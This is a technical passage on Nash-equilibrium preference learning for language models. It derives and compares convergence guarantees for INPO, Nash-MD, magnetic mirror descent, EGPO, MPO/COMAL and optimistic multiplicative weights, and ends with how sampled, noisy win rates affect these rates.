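Zhou and colleagues object that the assumption on B is unverified, and that verifying it is not straightforward. For exact updates, though, a short induction settles it. Let d_t(y) be the log-ratio of π_t to π_ref before normalisation. The update says

d_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) d_t(y) + ηβ · (r_t(y)/β),

which is a weighted average of d_t(y) and r_t(y)/β as long as ηβ ≤ 1. INPO starts at π_ref, where d_1 = 0, and win rates lie between 0 and 1, so d_t(y) always stays between 0 and 1/β. Normalising subtracts a number in the same range. Hence B = 1/β is enough, C equals 1, and the earlier worry about long responses disappears. The argument even survives noisy win rates, provided the estimates stay between 0 and 1.

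If inexact training makes each round's fit miss its target log-probabilities by up to δ, the bound on the log-ratios grows by up to 2δ/(ηβ), and this amount increases as the step size η shrinks. The objection therefore still applies to language models, but because of inexact training rather than a flaw in the update.

Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, a multi-turn method with the same OMD update, has a last-policy convergence guarantee whose rate depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any response. This probability is extremely small for language models. The induction also shows that exact updates starting from the reference avoid this dependence.

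### Changing the opponent: Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, differs from INPO's update in one place. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

μ_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) / N_t,

where N_t makes the probabilities sum to 1. It then measures each response's win rate q_t(y) against μ_t instead of π_t, and sets

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ μ_t(y) · e^(η q_t(y)).

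So the mixture is both the opponent and the starting point of the step, which makes the proof unusually clean. Applying the identity from the regret analysis to a step that starts at μ_t, with Hoeffding's lemma for the normaliser, gives

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ μ_t) − η(J(π_β, μ_t) − 1/2) + η²/8.

The definition of μ_t implies, for every policy π,

KL(π ‖ μ_t) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π ‖ π_t) + ηβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log N_t.

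Setting π = μ_t makes the left side zero, so log N_t ≤ −ηβ KL(μ_t ‖ π_ref). Now set π = π_β and substitute into the first inequality:

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) − η(J_β(π_β, μ_t) − 1/2) + η²/8.

The win rate and the two penalties together form the payoff of the regularised game, in which the payoff of π_β is always at least 1/2, so we can drop the middle term. The remaining expression contains no log-ratio, so Nash-MD needs no assumption like INPO's.

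Munos and colleagues use a more general inequality, which gives 2η² in place of η²/8. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), they obtain KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)), and using η²/8 instead improves this to 1/(2β²(T + 1)). Neither bound depends on the number of responses or on the starting policy. The first step has η = 1/β, so the current policy has no weight in the mixture and the next policy is the regularised best response to the reference.

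If the KL error is 0.1, Pinsker's inequality implies that any rival's win rate against π_T exceeds its win rate against π_β by at most about 0.22. This does not by itself bound the duality gap of the regularised game. Zhou and colleagues point out that their method of deriving such a bound also requires control of the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_T ‖ π_β), which the Nash-MD theorem does not bound.

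The proof is not the only reason the steps have to shrink. With a constant step, Nash-MD generally settles at the wrong policy, because its win rates come from the mixture and not from the policy itself. In the running example, with a reference close to uniform, β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, its distance from π_β is about 8% of the distance between π_β and the uniform policy. Zhou and colleagues saw this in simulations with ten responses and random win rates, where Nash-MD's error fell quickly and then levelled off.

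The mixture is also hard to compute for language models, because N_t requires a sum over all texts. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token log-probabilities and normalise after every token, which gives a different policy from mixing full responses. Suppose both models begin a response with token a or b with equal probability. After a, one model continues with c 90% of the time and d otherwise, and the other does the reverse. After b there is only one continuation. An equal geometric mixture of the full responses starts with a only 37.5% of the time, because the models disagree about what follows a. The token-by-token version starts with a 50% of the time, because it normalises the first token's probabilities without accounting for later tokens. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

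### A constant step: magnetic mirror descent

Both 1/T bounds treat the overshoot as if it were always as large as it could be. But u_t becomes nearly constant as the policy approaches π_β, so the overshoot shrinks along with the error. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, used this to prove a linear rate, meaning that the error falls by a constant factor in every round. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, chooses

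π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises η⟨r_t, π⟩ − ηβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_t).

The reference acts as the "magnet". Solving as before gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ (π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_t(y)))^(1/(1+ηβ)).

If η ≤ β/L², then

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ π_t)/(1 + ηβ).

L measures how strongly a change in policy can change the payoffs. In a matrix game it is the largest payoff in absolute value. For win rates L would be 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each one leaves the game unchanged and lowers L to 1/2, so η ≤ 4β is enough. The theorem covers a much wider class of problems, including games with several moves and hidden information. Sokota and colleagues confirmed the exponential convergence on poker variants and games derived from Diplomacy with up to 50 options per player. Wang and colleagues base MPO on the same theorem, but also move the reference during training, which the next section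 covers.

The step-size condition is needed because the update uses r_t instead of r_{t+1}, the same mismatch that optimistic updates are meant to correct. This mismatch causes an error proportional to the step size times the remaining distance to π_β. The pull toward the reference model can offset this error only if the step size is small compared with β.

Magnetic mirror descent is also equivalent to INPO's update. If η′ = η/(1 + ηβ), then 1/(1 + ηβ) = 1 − η′β, and the formula above becomes INPO's with step size η′. Sokota and colleagues prove this kind of equivalence in general. INPO's exact update therefore converges linearly with a small constant step, without any assumption on log-ratios, which is faster than the 1/T rate in INPO's own theorem. Zhou and colleagues also understate the guarantee in their comparison, where they list OMD as having one only for the average policy. In their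 simulations, OMD kept pace with their own method when β was large, as expected from the linear rate.

### A trial step first: EGPO

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step to find out approximately what r_{t+1} will be. Let r_{t+½} be the win rates against the trial policy π_{t+½}. Each round computes

π_{t+½}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_t(y)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_{t+½}(y)).

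Both steps start from π_t. The trial step is INPO's update, and the real step repeats it with the newer win rates. The rule simplifies the two-player "predictive update" in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021). It needs only one player because a preference game is symmetric.

To see why the error contracts, take logarithms of the real step. The equilibrium formula allows us to replace log π_ref(y) with log π_β(y) − r_β(y)/β plus a constant, where r_β(y) is the win rate against π_β. This gives

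log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_β(y) + η(r_{t+½}(y) − r_β(y)) + constant.

Average both sides over π_{t+½}, then over π_β, and subtract. The constant cancels. The win rates also cancel, by the right-angle identity, because r_{t+½} and r_β are the win rates against exactly the two policies used for averaging. Written as divergences, the rest is

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) = (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) − ηβ KL(π_{t+½} ‖ π_β) − (1 − ηβ) KL(π_{t+½} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_{t+½} ‖ π_{t+1}).

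Only the last term can do harm. It measures how far the real step lands from the trial step, and the two differ only because the win rates changed from r_t to r_{t+½}. Let b be the sum of the absolute changes in probability between π_t and π_{t+½}. No win rate can change by more than b/2, as the section on optimistic updates showed, so the changes lie in a range of width at most b. Hoeffding's lemma and then Pinsker's inequality give

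KL(π_{t+½} ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ η²b²/8 ≤ (η²/4) KL(π_{t+½} ‖ π_t).

If η²/4 ≤ 1 − ηβ, the third term covers this, and

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t).

Any step size up to 1/(β + 1/2) satisfies the condition, so with the trial step, the step size no longer has to be small compared with β.

### Does the rate depend on the number of responses?

The theorem that Zhou and colleagues state has the same contraction factor, 1 − ηβ, but a far stricter condition:

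η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1),

where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.01, the largest permitted step is about 0.0005, and the error falls by a factor of e only once every 200,000 steps or so. For a language model, |Y| is the number of possible texts, and the guaranteed progress per step is zero for any practical purpose.

The factor |Y| comes from a loose inequality in their proof. To bound how much a change in one policy affects the win rates, they use the largest row sum in the win-rate table, which can be as large as |Y|. The derivation above uses the largest single entry instead, as Cen and colleagues did for the original method. Cen and colleagues' step size can be as large as a constant divided by the sum of the penalty strength and the largest payoff, and their number of rounds depends at most logarithmically on the number of options. They write the largest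 entry with a symbol that often stands for the largest row sum, which may explain the extra factor. Their result covers an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a uniform reference, while the derivation above works for any reference that gives every response some probability.

With the weaker condition, β = 0.01 allows η ≈ 1.96, and the error falls by a factor of e about every 51 steps. The next table compares the four updates on a task with 1,000 responses. Training starts from a uniform reference and must bring KL(π_β ‖ π_T) down to 0.1 at β = 0.01. The starting error is at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The last column uses the smaller constants: η²/8 for Nash-MD, L = 1/2 for magnetic mirror descent and the larger step for EGPO. For INPO, the bound on d_t limits the range of u_t to 2, so η²/2 replaces 8η²C².

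| Update | Win-rate measurements per round | Rounds by the published bound | Rounds with smaller constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, shrinking steps | 1 | 3,200,000 | 200,000 |
| Nash-MD, shrinking steps | 1 | 800,000 | 50,000 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 1 | 42,000 | 10,600 |
| EGPO | 2 | 850,000 | 214 |

By its published theorem, EGPO is slower here than Nash-MD despite its linear rate, but with the right norm it is by far the fastest. For small β, magnetic mirror descent needs about 1/(4β²) rounds to reduce the error by a factor of e, and EGPO needs about 1/(2β), so the advantage of looking ahead grows as the penalty weakens. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's lead over the other methods was likewise largest at β = 0.01, the smallest penalty they singled out.

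All these counts assume exact win rates. Zhou and colleagues also allow independent errors with mean zero in each response's estimated win rate. The expected error then satisfies

E[KL(π_β ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β,

where π_0 is the starting policy and σ² measures the size of the noise. The noise leaves the rate alone but adds a floor. If each estimate comes from one verdict, σ² is 1/4, and with 1,000 responses and β = 0.01 the floor is about 800, far above the starting error. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 8,000 comparisons for every response in each of the two measurements. The published floor doesn't depend on η, but that too is an effect of the proof. Splitting the terms differently multiplies the floor by 2η for step sizes up to 1, provided β ≤ 1/2. Smaller steps then average out more of the noise, at the cost of slower convergence.

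### Extragradient and optimistic steps

EGPO has to measure win rates twice in every round. It can't reuse the second measurement, because the next trial step needs the win rates against π_{t+1}. Zhou and colleagues list the extra measurement as a limitation.

An optimistic update needs only one. With the auxiliary policy ρ_t in the role of EGPO's π_t, the regularised version is

π_t(y) ∝ ρ_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_{t−1}(y)),

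ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_t(y)).

When β = 0, this is the two-step rule behind ONPO. The penalty now appears in the exponents instead of in the payoff the learner has to predict, which avoids the logarithm that made the earlier cancellation fail.

In the running example, the reuse slows convergence only slightly. With a uniform reference and η = 0.5, the linear approximation near equilibrium gives the following change per round in the policy's distance from equilibrium. Distance is the length of the arrow from the earlier section, and the KL error changes about twice as fast.

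| Update | Measurements | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMD (INPO) | 1 | +0.37% | +0.32% | −0.12% |
| Nash-MD | 1 | +0.37% | +0.32% | −0.13% |
| Extragradient (EGPO) | 2 | −0.37% | −0.42% | −0.87% |
| Optimistic | 1 | −0.38% | −0.43% | −0.88% |

At β = 0.001 the pull towards the reference model is too weak for this step size, and the one-measurement methods without a prediction still spiral outwards. The optimistic and extragradient updates converge at almost the same speed, so the optimistic update needs half as many comparisons. Cen and colleagues prove the same kind of linear rate for both, again almost independent of the number of options. They also show that their optimistic version, with decreasing steps, has regret of order log T in the regularised game against any opponent. The extragradient step still has the practical advantage that its first measurement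 is always current, which helps when a large or noisy update moves the policy abruptly and makes the previous round's win rates a poor forecast.

### One gradient in place of an inner minimisation

Where INPO and ONPO leave an inner minimisation unfinished, EGPO can make each of its two steps with a single gradient. Suppose that the policy has a separate parameter θ(y) for each of n responses, with π(y) ∝ e^(θ(y)). For a given opponent, let r(y) be the win rate of y against it, and define

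g(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.

If g is constant, π is the regularised best response to that opponent. The loss is a version of online IPO, the average of (g(y) − g(y′))² over pairs of responses, with the opponent held fixed during differentiation. If y and y′ are independent and uniform over all n responses, this average is twice the variance of g, and its derivative with respect to θ(y) is

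(4/n) · (g(y) − the average of g).

A gradient step of size ηβn/4 therefore changes θ(y) by −ηβ g(y), plus a constant that normalisation removes. Substituting the definition of g gives

new θ(y) = (1 − ηβ) θ(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η r(y) + constant,

which is exactly the step EGPO needs. With π_t as the opponent, it produces the trial policy. The real step goes back to the parameters of π_t and takes the gradient there again, this time with π_{t+½} as the opponent. Zhou and colleagues show that other updates fit the same form. Using only the first gradient gives OMD, and using the mixture μ_t as the opponent gives Nash-MD.

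The equivalence depends on sampling y and y′ uniformly. As long as the pairs cover all responses, their distribution doesn't change the minimiser of this loss, but it does change a single gradient. If both responses come from π_t, the derivative becomes

4π_t(y) · (g(y) − the average of g over π_t),

so each response moves in proportion to its current probability. At the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient weights A's correction two and a half times as heavily as C's. A response with a probability of one in a million hardly moves at all, even if it would beat everything else. The gradient still vanishes at π_β, but the contraction proof no longer applies. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this version of online IPO failed to reach a linear rate even with exact win rates.

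For a language model, uniform sampling would produce almost nothing but meaningless strings, so Zhou and colleagues treat Y as the set of meaningful responses. They approximate a uniform draw by sampling from the current model at temperature 2, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each token's relative probability, which flattens the distribution but leaves it far from uniform. If the model prefers one of two tokens by 2 to 1 at each of 200 positions, then at temperature 2 the response that always takes the likelier token is still about 10³⁰ times as probable as the one that never does. The number n in the step size is also unknown, so in practice it becomes part of the learning rate. A network's shared parameters still cause the side effects described earlier. The single-gradient method avoids the error of an unfinished inner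 minimisation, but for neural networks it is no longer the update the theorem describes.

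## Convergence of the final policy to the equilibrium of the original game

With plain updates, only the average policy converges to a Nash policy. With regularised updates, the last policy converges, but generally to the equilibrium of a different game. Researchers have found three ways to make the last policy converge to an equilibrium of the original preference game: making the penalty so weak that it has little effect, moving the reference policy during training, or using optimistic updates with no penalty.

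### A penalty weak enough to ignore

In the running example, let the reference policy be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 0.1. The regularised equilibrium is about (0.410, 0.253, 0.337). C still beats this equilibrium policy 54.7% of the time, so the policy's duality gap in the original game is 0.094. The reference policy has a gap of 0.12, so solving the regularised game exactly removes only about a fifth of that gap.

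The equilibrium formula gives the size of this bias exactly. Its logarithm is r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant, where r(y) is the win rate of y against π_β. Averaging over π_β turns the left side into 1/2 and the log-ratio into KL(π_β ‖ π_ref). Subtracting the average and taking the best response y gives

DualGap(π_β) = 2β · (max log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)).

The response that best exploits π_β is therefore the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor. In the example this is C, whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.337 before the penalty stopped the increase. No probability can exceed 1, so the log-ratio is at most D, the largest value of −log π_ref(y). The bias is therefore at most 2βD. For a uniform reference over |Y| responses, D = log|Y|.

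Zhou and colleagues use a bound of this kind to carry EGPO over to the original game. They start from a uniform reference and set β = ε/(4 log|Y|), where ε is the gap they want to reach. The bias is then at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the distance between the last policy and π_β. Moving from π_β to π_T changes no win rate by more than half the total change in probability, so Pinsker's inequality gives

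DualGap(π_T) ≤ 2β log|Y| + √(2 KL(π_β ‖ π_T)).

It is therefore enough to reduce the KL error to ε²/8. At EGPO's linear rate, this takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) rounds. With the chosen β, that is on the order of 1/(ηε), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the bound in their theorem.

The published theorem has the same step-size condition discussed in the last section, so its number of rounds also grows with |Y|. The larger step derived there removes this dependence. With 2²⁰⁰ equally likely responses, D is again about 139, and reaching a gap of 0.1 requires β ≈ 0.00018 and roughly 32,000 rounds of two measurements each. The average policy of optimistic updates reaches the same gap in about 2,800 rounds of one measurement each.

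Magnetic mirror descent would take far longer, because the 1/β² or so rounds it needs amount to 1/ε² in terms of the gap.

A very weak penalty also does little to keep the model near its reference, and it raises the error floor that noisy win rates add to EGPO's bound.

### Moving the reference

MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the penalty at a useful strength and moves the reference instead. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, propose the same scheme. Each outer round solves a regularised game, using an inner solver such as magnetic mirror descent or INPO, and the solution becomes the next reference. If π⁽ᵏ⁾ is the reference in outer round k, the next one satisfies

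π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(y) ∝ π⁽ᵏ⁾(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the win rate of y against π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

This is the ideal update from the section on optimism, which a learner can't compute in one step but the inner solver can find by repeated trial. With 1/β as the step size, the earlier inequality applies to every Nash policy π⋆:

KL(π⋆ ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁾) − KL(π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁾).

Each change of reference therefore brings the policy closer to equilibrium by at least the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Optimisation theorists call this procedure the proximal-point or conceptual prox method, and a version of it helped train an AI system to play the board game Stratego.

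In the running example with β = 0.1, the first outer round moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.410, 0.253, 0.337), as above, and the second moves it to about (0.328, 0.296, 0.376). The KL distance from the uniform equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.019 to 0.005, and the duality gap from 0.12 to 0.094 to 0.028. Near the equilibrium, each outer round multiplies the distance to it (the length of the arrow from earlier) by 1/√(1 + 0.03/β²), which is exactly 1/2 at β = 0.1, about 0.06 at β = 0.01 and 0.985 at β = 1. A weaker penalty therefore reduces the number of outer rounds needed, but makes each inner game harder to solve.

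Wang and colleagues prove that the distance to the nearest Nash policy strictly decreases until the reference is itself a Nash policy, and that the references converge to one. Liu and colleagues prove the same kind of convergence for any β > 0, so β need not shrink over time. This follows from the inequality because the movements KL(π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁾) add up to at most the initial distance and so must tend to zero. If some response still won more than half the time against the limiting policy, its log-probability would eventually rise by nearly the same positive amount in every round, which can't go on forever.

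COMAL's theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can give. MPO's theorem only requires the starting policy to give every response positive probability, so COMAL's stronger assumption may not be necessary.

In a test with three responses, Liu and colleagues gave B a 90% win rate over A, C a 90% win rate over B, and A an 80% win rate over C. The only Nash equilibrium policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), plain mirror descent, SPPO and repeated IPO cycled without converging. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. INPO settled at a policy other than the equilibrium, as the bias formula predicts, and COMAL reached the equilibrium.

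### Rates and unfinished inner games

Both convergence theorems are asymptotic, so neither gives a number of outer rounds that guarantees a certain gap for the last reference. For the average of K successive solutions, summing the identity behind the inequality bounds the gap by 2βD/K, which for K = 1 is the bias bound for a fixed reference. However, these methods were meant to avoid averaging.

Published convergence rates for MPO differ. Zhou and colleagues list its convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, report that its last policy reaches a gap of ε after about 1/ε² rounds. This rate matches the one computed above for magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference and a very weak penalty, so it may describe that version rather than the one with a moving reference.

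The inner solver also has to stop after finitely many steps, so the new reference may satisfy its defining equation only up to an error e(y) in each log-probability. If the largest and smallest errors differ by δ, the upper bound on KL(π⋆ ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) rises by at most δ. The general inequality has no factor that shrinks old errors, so they can add up over the outer rounds. If their sum is finite, the distance to equilibrium at least stays bounded. Wang and colleagues also extend their analysis to approximate inner solutions.

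A fixed reference can keep these errors from accumulating. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise distance from two policies at once: the original reference, with strength β, and the previous outer policy, with strength γ. Each inner game then has a total penalty of β + γ, with a weighted geometric mixture of the two policies as its reference. The outer policies converge at a linear rate:

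KL(π_β ‖ π⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ (1 + β/(2γ))^(−k) · KL(π_β ‖ π⁽⁰⁾) + w²/(2β²).

Here w measures the inner error as the largest difference between responses in the inner game's payoff, including the penalties. An exact solution makes this payoff equal for all responses. At β = 0.01, w = 0.01 allows an error of 0.5, and w = 0.001 allows an error of 0.005.

This method converges to π_β, not to the equilibrium of the original game. Letting β go to zero would turn it into COMAL, but the guaranteed rate would vanish and the error term would grow without limit. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that online IPO's last policy converges for certain policies with shared parameters, but only if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its parameters. The second anchor addresses this condition, since a large γ makes the inner games meet it even when β is small.

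Their practical method, Nash Prox, doesn't solve separate inner games. Its second anchor is a running average of the model's recent weights, updated slightly at every gradient step. COMAL's language-model version has separate stages, but only a few. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 42 iterations and describe changing the reference once, after the twelfth. In the first stage they set η = 500 and β ≈ 0.0007, but their theorem for the inner solver requires a step size of at most about 0.0013. As with INPO and SPPO, stopping the optimiser early probably limited each update more than η did.

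### Optimistic updates without a penalty

OMWU, the optimistic rule from earlier, needs neither a reference nor an inner game. Chen and colleagues prove that its last policy converges linearly to a Nash policy after a burn-in phase, if some Nash policy gives every response positive probability.

There may be many Nash policies, which is realistic for text because two paraphrases with identical win rates can split their combined probability in any proportion. The relevant one is π⋆, the Nash policy with the smallest KL distance from the starting policy. Under the full-support assumption, every Nash policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so each update changes the KL distance from all of them by the same amount, and π⋆ stays the closest throughout training.

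The rate depends on n, the number of responses, and on two properties of the game:

- p is the smallest probability that π⋆ gives to any response.
- C measures how strongly win rates react to a policy's distance from equilibrium. For each policy that is not an equilibrium, divide the largest deviation of any response's win rate from 1/2 by the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the policy and its closest Nash policy. C is the smallest such ratio.

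In the running example, p = 1/3 and C = 0.225. For any step size below 1, the theorem says that after a burn-in of T₀ rounds the auxiliary policy ρ_t satisfies

KL(π⋆ ‖ ρ_t) ≤ p · exp(−c η² p³ C² (t − T₀)),

where c does not depend on the game if η stays clear of its upper limit. Unless η is tiny or close to that limit, T₀ is at most of order K³η²n²/(C⁴p⁶), with K = KL(π⋆ ‖ ρ_1).

Wei and colleagues proved linear convergence for OMWU in 2020, assuming the equilibrium is unique. Their burn-in contains the factor n^(4/p) and their rate the factor n^(−3/p). With ten responses and p = 0.05, these are 10⁸⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁰. The corresponding factors in the new theorem, n²/p⁶ and p³, are about 6 × 10⁹ and 1/8,000. The new bound is much better, but its burn-in is still far too long for language models. Since p can't exceed 1/n, the burn-in grows at least like n⁸ when the other quantities are fixed. Chen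 and colleagues say that neither part of their bound is tight.

The improvement comes from tracking responses that the policy rarely gives. The proof starts from a quantity close to KL(π⋆ ‖ ρ_t) that never increases. In each round, this quantity falls by an amount that reflects how far the policy moves. Progress can therefore stall far from equilibrium if the policy hardly moves, which happens when the common responses are nearly balanced among themselves and some rare response beats them.

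If the policy starts uniform, the probability of that rare response can't fall below n^(−1/p), because π⋆ gives every response at least p and the KL distance from π⋆ never exceeds its initial value. With n = 10 and p = 0.05, this minimum is 10⁻²⁰. The older analysis used such a tiny probability to bound the progress made in every round. But when a response beats the current policy, its probability grows exponentially. If it wins 60% of the time and η = 0.5, its log-probability increases by about 0.05 per round, so it needs only about 900 rounds to rise from 10⁻²⁰ to a substantial probability. The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the smallest probability, so it grows polynomially in 1/p rather than exponentially.

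### How plausible is full support?

The assumption is very strong for text. If a Nash policy gives every response positive probability, every response must win exactly half its comparisons against that policy. A garbled answer would have to do as well against the equilibrium as the best answer does. No such equilibrium exists if even one response loses to all the others.

Full support is rare even without bad answers. Suppose the number of responses n is odd and each pair's margin is an independent random draw, equally likely to favour either response, with no ties. Then, up to scaling, only one set of weights makes every response win half the time, and these weights form a policy only if they all have the same sign. Reversing all the results of one response flips the sign of its weight, so all sign patterns are equally likely and the chance of full support is 1/2^(n−1), or 1/4 for three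 responses and about one in a thousand for eleven. For an even number of responses, the chance is zero.

It seems plausible that OMWU quickly drives the probabilities of bad responses towards zero and then behaves as if those responses didn't exist, but the theorem doesn't cover this because its bounds become infinite when p = 0. The result of Wei and colleagues and ONPO's last-policy theorem both allow unused responses but require a unique equilibrium. The explicit constants in Wei and colleagues' result are the exponential ones.

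Chen and colleagues tested the method on games that mostly met the assumption by construction. They drew random policies and chose win rates that made those policies equilibria. In games with ten responses and a separate parameter for each, OMWU's duality gap fell linearly on a logarithmic scale every time, while the regularised methods levelled off at a value that depended on β. With a small neural network and 100 responses, OMWU still did best. SPPO, MPO and ONPO, which minimise an inner loss, failed to converge with ten gradient steps per inner problem, although they took three to ten times as long to run. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

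### Why the last optimistic policy can be slow

Any bound on the gap of OMWU's last policy that goes to zero must depend on the particular game, not only on the number of options and the number of rounds. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. For every small δ, they give a game with two options per player in which the gap is still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds.

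Their game has different payoffs for the two players, so it isn't a preference game. With only two responses, a preference game can't have a unique equilibrium that mixes both. But the same mechanism appears with three. Let A beat B and C beat A, each with probability 0.8 as before, and let B beat C with probability only 0.503. The Nash policy is about (0.005, 0.4975, 0.4975). From a uniform start with η = 0.5, a small-step approximation predicts the following course:

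1. C gains at first because it beats A, and B loses ground because A beats it. Once C is common, A shrinks too, and the policy approaches (0, 0.13, 0.87).
2. B now gains on C, but its advantage is so small that it needs about 1,300 rounds to draw level. A keeps losing to C throughout, and its probability falls to about 10⁻³⁵.
3. When B overtakes C, A becomes the best reply. But A needs about another 1,300 rounds to make up for its earlier losses, and B keeps growing in the meantime. The policy passes the equilibrium and approaches (0, 0.87, 0.13), which A beats about 70% of the time.

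The duality gap stays below 0.01 for more than a thousand rounds and then rises back to about 0.4. If B's advantage over C were ten times smaller, the rise would come ten times later and the final gap would be about the same.

This happens because OMWU adds up all past win rates without discounting old ones. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues with δ = 0.01, the probability of one player's second option fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and they had to compute with 1,000 digits to follow the dynamics. They expect that decreasing the step size over time would not help, because the players would then take even longer to correct their course. The same cycles appeared in their simulations with adaptive step sizes.

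*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* explains the stall through the KL distance from equilibrium. For two players with a unique equilibrium that uses every option, and for a small step size η, this distance falls in each round by between 1/20 and 5/4 of η² times the variance of the payoffs. The variance is taken over each player's current policy, so options that a player almost never picks contribute almost nothing. In the second stage above, only B and C count, and their win rates differ by 0.003, so the variance is at most about two millionths and the KL distance hardly changes for thousands of rounds.

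The same paper proves a linear rate that improves on that of Wei and colleagues but still contains a factor exponential in 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. It also proves a lower bound with a similar exponential dependence. This need not conflict with the polynomial constants of Chen and colleagues, because the lower bound covers only the first T rounds of a game chosen to suit T, while their theorem allows slow progress during a long burn-in and guarantees the faster rate only afterwards. The lower bound also uses games with two options per player, which can't be preference games with a unique mixed equilibrium.

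Keeping the best policy instead of the last one helps if one measures quality by the duality gap. In games with two options per player and a uniform start, the smallest gap in the first T rounds is at most of order √(log T/T), with no constants that depend on the game. No such guarantee exists for the distance from the equilibrium, because for every T there is a game in which all of the first T policies stay far from it. For example, the policy (0, 0.13, 0.87) has a gap of only about 0.005, although its probabilities are far from those of the Nash policy. The gap is the more relevant measure for preference learning, but estimating it for a language model requires finding the model's strongest opponent.

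Some algorithms avoid the problem by forgetting past losses. One is optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which measures distance by squared differences in probability. It cuts probabilities off at zero, so an option at zero stops accumulating losses. The gap of its last policy falls at a rate of 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game. Zhou and colleagues rule it out for language models because it requires adjusting the probability of every possible response directly.

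The KL penalty also makes an algorithm discount old win rates. In the regularised updates, a win rate from s rounds ago has (1 − ηβ)^s times the weight of a new one, so its influence fades after about 1/(ηβ) rounds. This is why EGPO with a weak penalty can have a guaranteed rate that doesn't depend on the equilibrium's smallest probability or on how the win rates react. MPO and COMAL discount old win rates within each inner game but not from one inner game to the next. The log-ratio between the latest reference and the first is the sum of the win rates from all outer rounds, divided by β. In the three-response game, their references should therefore overshoot in the same way once B's advantage over C is small compared with β. A general rate for the last reference would then have to depend on the game, as it does for OMWU.

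## What changes when preferences must be sampled

The rates so far assume that the learner is given r_t(y), the exact win rate of every response against the current policy. In practice it has a limited number of preference judgments on responses sampled from some model. These give only noisy estimates of the win rates, and no estimate for responses that the policy never samples.

### Noise in the forecast

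Suppose the learner compares each response with m fresh responses from π_t. Its estimate is r_t(y) + e_t(y), where the error e_t(y) is zero on average and has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√m). The optimistic update relies on the change between successive estimates, which is now

(r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)) + (e_t(y) − e_{t−1}(y)).

The first bracket is at most half of Δπ_t, so it shrinks as the policy settles, and the 1/T proof depends on this. The second bracket has a standard deviation of up to 1/√(2m), however little the policy moves. In the running example, the first update changed C's win rate by 0.006. With 100 comparisons per response, the noise in the difference is about 0.07, more than ten times the change itself. Reducing the noise to 0.006 would take about 14,000 comparisons per response in every round, and the true change keeps getting smaller.

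Let v be the average over rounds of max_y |e_t(y) − e_{t−1}(y)|². For η ≤ 1/2, the negative term in the regret bound still offsets the policy's own movement, but the noise leaves a bound of roughly D/η + 2ηvT. The best step size is then proportional to 1/√T, and the gap of the average policy falls at the old 1/√T rate. A different update rule would not avoid this, because the errors in a response's total win rate add up like a random walk, leaving an error of about √T in each total after T rounds.

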